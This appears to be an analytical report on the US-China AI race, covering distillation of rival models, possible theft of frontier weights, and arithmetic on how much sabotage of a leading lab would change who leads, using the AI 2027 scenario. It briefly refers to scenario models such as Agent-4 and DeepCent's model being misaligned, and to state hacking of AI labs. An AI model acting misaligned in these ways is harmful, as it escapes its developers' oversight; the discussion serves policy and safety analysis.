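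Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is even cheaper. Developers routinely distill their own models. For instance, Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, often by sending it huge numbers of questions through fake accounts or middlemen.

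In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using distillation to copy abilities from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think it makes developing a model significantly faster and cheaper. China rejects such charges, and its embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

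The warning lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The error is a reason to be careful with the warning's dates, but it doesn't refute the general charge, which American developers had already made based on their own records.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. One researcher estimated that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. According to another estimate, DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. CNAS concludes that even a third of the copied material would be orders of magnitude larger than R1's fine-tuning data, but by its own figures a third would be only about 8 to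 21 times as large, which is still a lot of training data.

Nobody knows how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. Mahmood argues that Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind American ones because it takes that long to distill a new model and release the result. But the lag could have other causes, such as published research or similar growth in both countries. CNAS points out that a direct test would require training the same large model with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

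One advantage of distillation for a country with few chips is that American data centers generate the training data. Its main weakness is that it requires access to the model. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own use, so outsiders can't buy its answers. A rival has more reason to steal the weights the longer developers hold back their best models.

A copied model can also contain flaws that the original's owner planted. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. This is a mild, defensive form of covert degradation. It could harm an honest customer whom a company mistook for a distiller.

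### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

Many security specialists expect a state to steal a frontier model. At the November 2024 FAR.Labs workshop, 21 of 27 respondents (78 percent) agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. Dean interprets this as a sign that current security is far from able to stop states. The 78 percent is the share of respondents who agreed, not an estimate of the probability of theft. Someone who put the odds at 60 percent could have agreed, as could someone who put them at 95.

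As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. In February, Google reported many distillation attempts but no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced hacking groups, which are typically state-sponsored (SecurityBrief UK, *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*, 2026).

Some employees of American AI companies reportedly believe that states regularly steal frontier weights. Mahmood repeats this claim from Harris and Harris's report, so the two count as one source. The claim could still be true, since a victim might never notice a theft, and a government that did notice might keep it secret.

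In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint described a group, apparently aligned with China, that posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal AI policy experts' passwords (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). Policy experts don't have access to model weights, but their email could reveal what the US government and AI companies are planning.

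The public record so far fits a follower that still finds copying worthwhile. Even Mahmood's brief, which has "sabotage" in its title, describes Chinese tampering with American models only as something that may happen soon. Its one actual example of slowing American AI is China's confiscation of DeepSeek researchers' passports, which keeps talent at home but does not interfere with any training run.

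Better protection against theft could lead China to choose sabotage instead. If American developers secured their weights, stopped distillation and kept their best models private, China would benefit less from American progress and so have less to lose by disrupting it. If China also believed AGI was near, sabotage might be its main remaining option. Developers therefore have reason to protect their power supply, code and checkpoints at the same time as their weights.

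## How large must a delay be to change who leads?

Based on AI 2027's figures for August 2027, China would have to stop OpenBrain's research completely for roughly two to five months to catch up. A partial slowdown would take much longer and might never be enough. A leader that wants to pause for safety needs its lead plus the rival's delay to be at least as long as the pause.

### Catching up at constant speed

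Progress can be measured in units, each equal to one month of research at the pace people would manage without AI. A company with a progress multiplier of 25 completes 25 units in a calendar month.

In August 2027, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 25, while DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 and is two months behind. If OpenBrain has worked at its current speed throughout those two months, the gap is 2 × 25, or 50 units.

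If Chinese hackers shut OpenBrain down and DeepCent carries on at 10 units a month, DeepCent needs five months to catch up. Its two-month lag amounts to 50 units because OpenBrain was progressing at 25 units a month.

If the attack only slows OpenBrain by a fraction *s*, the number of months DeepCent needs is

50 / (10 − 25 × (1 − *s*))

This works only if OpenBrain's remaining speed is below 10, which means a slowdown of more than 60 percent.

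| Slowdown of OpenBrain | OpenBrain's units per month | Monthly change in the gap | Time for DeepCent to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | +15 | Never |
| 30% | 17.5 | +7.5 | Never |
| 60% | 10 | 0 | Never |
| 80% | 5 | −5 | 10 months |
| 100% | 0 | −10 | 5 months |

Dean never puts the Chinese slowdown of OpenBrain above 5 percent.

Even a total outage does little for the follower if it is short. If OpenBrain lost a month, the gap would shrink from 50 units to 40. Once OpenBrain restarted, the gap would grow by 15 units a month and be back at 50 in 20 days.

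### When both projects are speeding up

Both companies speed up during the story. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, and if it rose steadily to 25 by August, OpenBrain completed about 33 units in those two months rather than 50. Dean has DeepCent's multiplier rising from 10 in August to 200 in December. On that path, DeepCent would complete 33 units in about 1.7 months, or 50 units in about 2.1.

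DeepCent would therefore need OpenBrain to stop for about two months, not five. DeepCent's multiplier in August is the one OpenBrain had in June, so if DeepCent goes through the same stages at the same pace, it reaches OpenBrain's August position in October.

The 60 percent threshold also depends on constant speeds. Sabotage delays the leader's next AI model as well as its current research, so the leader's multiplier rises more slowly than it would have. If both projects would otherwise go through the same stages at the same pace, the follower gains *s* months on the leader every month, and it draws level after

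lead / *s*

A 20 percent slowdown of the leader would take 10 months to erase a two-month lead, and a 5 percent slowdown would take 40. Any slowdown would eventually be enough, but a government that expects superintelligence by the end of the year needs one that works before then.

DeepCent probably can't match OpenBrain's earlier pace, since it has about half the compute. In the race ending, it falls from two months behind in August to three months behind in November, so it takes three months to make the progress OpenBrain made in two. At that rate, China would have to slow OpenBrain by more than a third just to stop falling further behind.

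The multipliers also leave out the growth in chips. OpenBrain's multiplier of 10 in June 2027 makes its overall progress only about five times as fast, because compute is still growing at the normal rate. Averaging the multiplier and compute growth in the same way for August gives an overall speed of 13 for OpenBrain and 5.5 for DeepCent. This lowers the constant-speed threshold only from 60 to 58 percent, so chip growth hardly matters as long as both companies get new chips at the usual rate. DeepCent may not, because the United States has just tightened its export restrictions.

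### What sabotage adds in the forecast

Dean's slowdown percentages make it possible to compare the gap with and without sabotage. All the figures below are in units per month.

| | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's loss to Chinese attacks | 0.8 | 53 |
| DeepCent's loss to American attacks | 1.1 | 133 |
| Growth of the gap with sabotage | 15 | 800 |
| Growth of the gap without sabotage | 14.7 | 719 |

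In August, hacking by both sides combined adds about a third of a unit of research a month to the American lead. OpenBrain does that much research in ten hours, so the race would have looked almost the same if neither government had attacked the other.

By December the hacking adds about 81 units a month, which is more substantial, though OpenBrain does that much research in about two and a half days. The effect is easier to judge in calendar time. If multipliers grow steadily between Dean's dates, DeepCent is in December where OpenBrain was about 53 days earlier. Without sabotage it would be about 38 days behind. So sabotage lengthens the American lead by about two weeks, but the United States would be ahead without it. (The story puts DeepCent three months behind by November, so the multipliers are only a rough guide to the lead.)

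### Retaliation

The August figures nearly cancel out even though American attacks slow DeepCent by 10 percent and Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by only 3 percent. This is because a month's outage would set OpenBrain back 25 units and DeepCent only 10. By December, the same outage would set them back 1,000 and 200 units, respectively.

This seems to favor the follower, which can do as much harm as the leader with much less effective attacks. But it's only an advantage if the leader doesn't hit back harder. Suppose China stops OpenBrain for a month and the United States then stops DeepCent for a month, with speeds constant:

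1. During the first month DeepCent gains 10 units, and the gap falls from 50 to 40.
2. During the second month OpenBrain gains 25 units, and the gap rises from 40 to 65.

DeepCent ends up further behind than it started, but closer than if nobody had attacked, in which case the gap would have grown to 80. The United States would have to keep DeepCent offline for two and a half months to cancel the whole benefit of the Chinese attack.

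If both projects are accelerating along the same path, retaliation is more effective. When each side delays the other by a month, DeepCent is still two months behind. China would then gain only if its attacks delayed OpenBrain more than American reprisals delayed DeepCent, which seems unlikely because China has the weaker hacking AI and most of its chips are in one place.

An exchange of sabotage that delayed both projects equally would not help a government that only wants to win, but it would appeal more to one that fears the technology itself, because both projects would reach dangerous capabilities later.

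### Buying time for safety

The leader may have a different reason to attack. In AI 2027, sabotage comes up in the October 2027 debate over Agent-4 as one way to pause for safety without giving up the two-month lead.

How much sabotage a pause requires depends on how long it lasts and whether the leader wants to still be ahead when it ends. If DeepCent keeps up OpenBrain's earlier pace, a two-month lead lets OpenBrain pause for two months before DeepCent catches up. For a longer pause, sabotage has to delay DeepCent by the extra time.

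| Length of the pause | Delay to DeepCent needed to finish level | Slowdown needed throughout the pause | Delay needed to keep the two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None | 1 month |
| 3 months | 1 month | 33% | 3 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 67% | 6 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | 83% | 12 months |

To keep its whole lead, the United States would have to stop DeepCent for as long as OpenBrain was paused.

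If sabotage slows the rival by a fraction *s* throughout, the longest pause the leader can take without being overtaken is

lead / (1 − *s*)

A 25 percent slowdown would stretch two months to 2.7 months, and a 40 percent slowdown, the highest figure in the forecast, would stretch them to 3.3. The extra time could be worthwhile if OpenBrain's safety researchers needed another month to finish a test, but it would be far too short for a year's work on alignment. A delay of ten months would probably require physical destruction on the scale of the strikes in the compute-denial model.

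A pause can also set a developer back by more than its length. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 and spends October training a model less capable than the one it had in September. Sabotage slows DeepCent by 25 percent, but over two months that gains OpenBrain only about two weeks, which isn't enough to save its lead.

A pause would also be hard to plan around sabotage, because its effects are so hard to predict that OpenBrain would have to stop first and hope that the sabotage delayed its rival.

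The bigger problem is that the sabotage makes the other project less safe. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. Chinese leaders settle for an alignment method that looks quick and unlikely to reduce performance much, chosen by people with less expertise than OpenBrain had in August. American attacks add to the pressure not to slow down. The write-up of the compute-denial model similarly predicts that a country under physical attack would move its AI work into hardened sites under military or intelligence control.

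Sabotage may therefore give American safety research more time while making a dangerous Chinese model more likely. Whether it improves safety overall depends on how far ahead the United States can stay and whether it can use the time to find a safety method that works. A delay is still useful if DeepCent would have built a misaligned AI anyway, but the attack could reduce safety overall if DeepCent might otherwise have agreed to slow down.

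### The gap in late 2026

The leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and the leading closed models are American. Outsiders can't compare the best models inside each country's companies, but they can use the difference between the best open-weight models and the best publicly available closed ones as a rough measure of the gap between the countries.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up how long ago a closed model had first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

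Other measurements give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported two estimates in September, one from an Epoch AI index and one based on how long a task the models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that the gap depended on whether the test questions were public. In October, Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared models' hacking ability. The best open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

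| Estimate | What it measures | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | About 3 months |
| Mozilla, citing Epoch AI | General ability | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |

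The private benchmarks may show a larger gap because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. If so, the general indexes could understate how far behind Chinese models are.

These gaps also vary a lot without any sabotage. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the gap grew to 93 days over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model came out. Raschka's figures for earlier flagship releases range from about two to six months. If hackers delayed a Chinese developer by a month, nobody could tell from this record.

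For sabotage, the gap in hacking ability matters more than the gap in general capability, and it seems to be wider. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Yet on Raschka's general measure, K3 was only 95 days behind at its release.

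At recent rates of improvement in AI hacking, a lead of six to seven months means American AI can handle hacking tasks two to three times as long as Chinese AI can. That is far short of the 23-fold advantage in Dean's poll, which suggests that AI hacking alone wouldn't hold China back much. Chinese models can also do harm despite being behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

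Unreleased models may make the real American lead longer than released models suggest. Raschka points out that companies could have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chinese companies could have done so too, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) observes that they seem to be starting to keep their best models private. Anthropic says the American lead is "at least several months" but calls such estimates uncertain. A government with good spies might know more, but it would still have to guess how quickly each side could turn an internal model into faster research.

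The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the delay needed to close the gap today. Dean's multipliers for December 2026 are 2 for OpenBrain and 1.5 for DeepCent. With a three-month lead, the gap is 6 units, and OpenBrain would have to stop for four months for DeepCent to catch up. With a six-month lead, it would have to stop for eight. A 25 percent slowdown would be enough to keep the gap from growing. That is far less than the slowdown needed in August 2027, because AI isn't yet speeding up the leader's research much more than the follower's. But even if China halved the leader's speed, it would need a year to close a three-month gap.

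The United States is in a stronger position than these gaps suggest because it has far more chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A Chinese attack that delayed one American company by a few months would not change that imbalance, and another American company might take the lead instead.

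Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in both policies. If its estimate is right, though, these policies would do far more than sabotage to let the United States pause for safety without losing its lead. With a 12-month lead, it could pause for six months and still be six months ahead.

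### If a small lead isn't decisive

These calculations show who would be ahead, which matters less if a small lead isn't decisive. Anthropic argues that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest in which a country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead by using them more widely in its economy and security services. If so, a month's delay would be a temporary setback.

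Anthropic thinks leads matter. It considers model quality the most important part of the contest, and it warns that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. In AI 2027, American officials worry that a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave a rival "blind and defenseless". If so, even a follower only six months behind might never catch up.

A limit on how far algorithms can improve would also make a lead less valuable. If Dean's multipliers rise steadily from August to December 2027, OpenBrain does about 88 years' worth of unaided research in those four months and DeepCent does about 21. If algorithmic improvements would run out after ten more years of unaided research, the upper figure in an example in AI 2027, both companies would reach the limit before the end of the year. DeepCent would then have caught up on algorithms without any sabotage, though OpenBrain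 would still have more chips.

The value of a delay depends on what the leader could do before the follower caught up. If the leader could disarm its rival in a few weeks, a delay of a few weeks might be worth a great deal. If it would need years to build new weapons, train its forces and reorganize its economy, the rival would have time to catch up, and neither side would have much reason to risk a war over a month of training.
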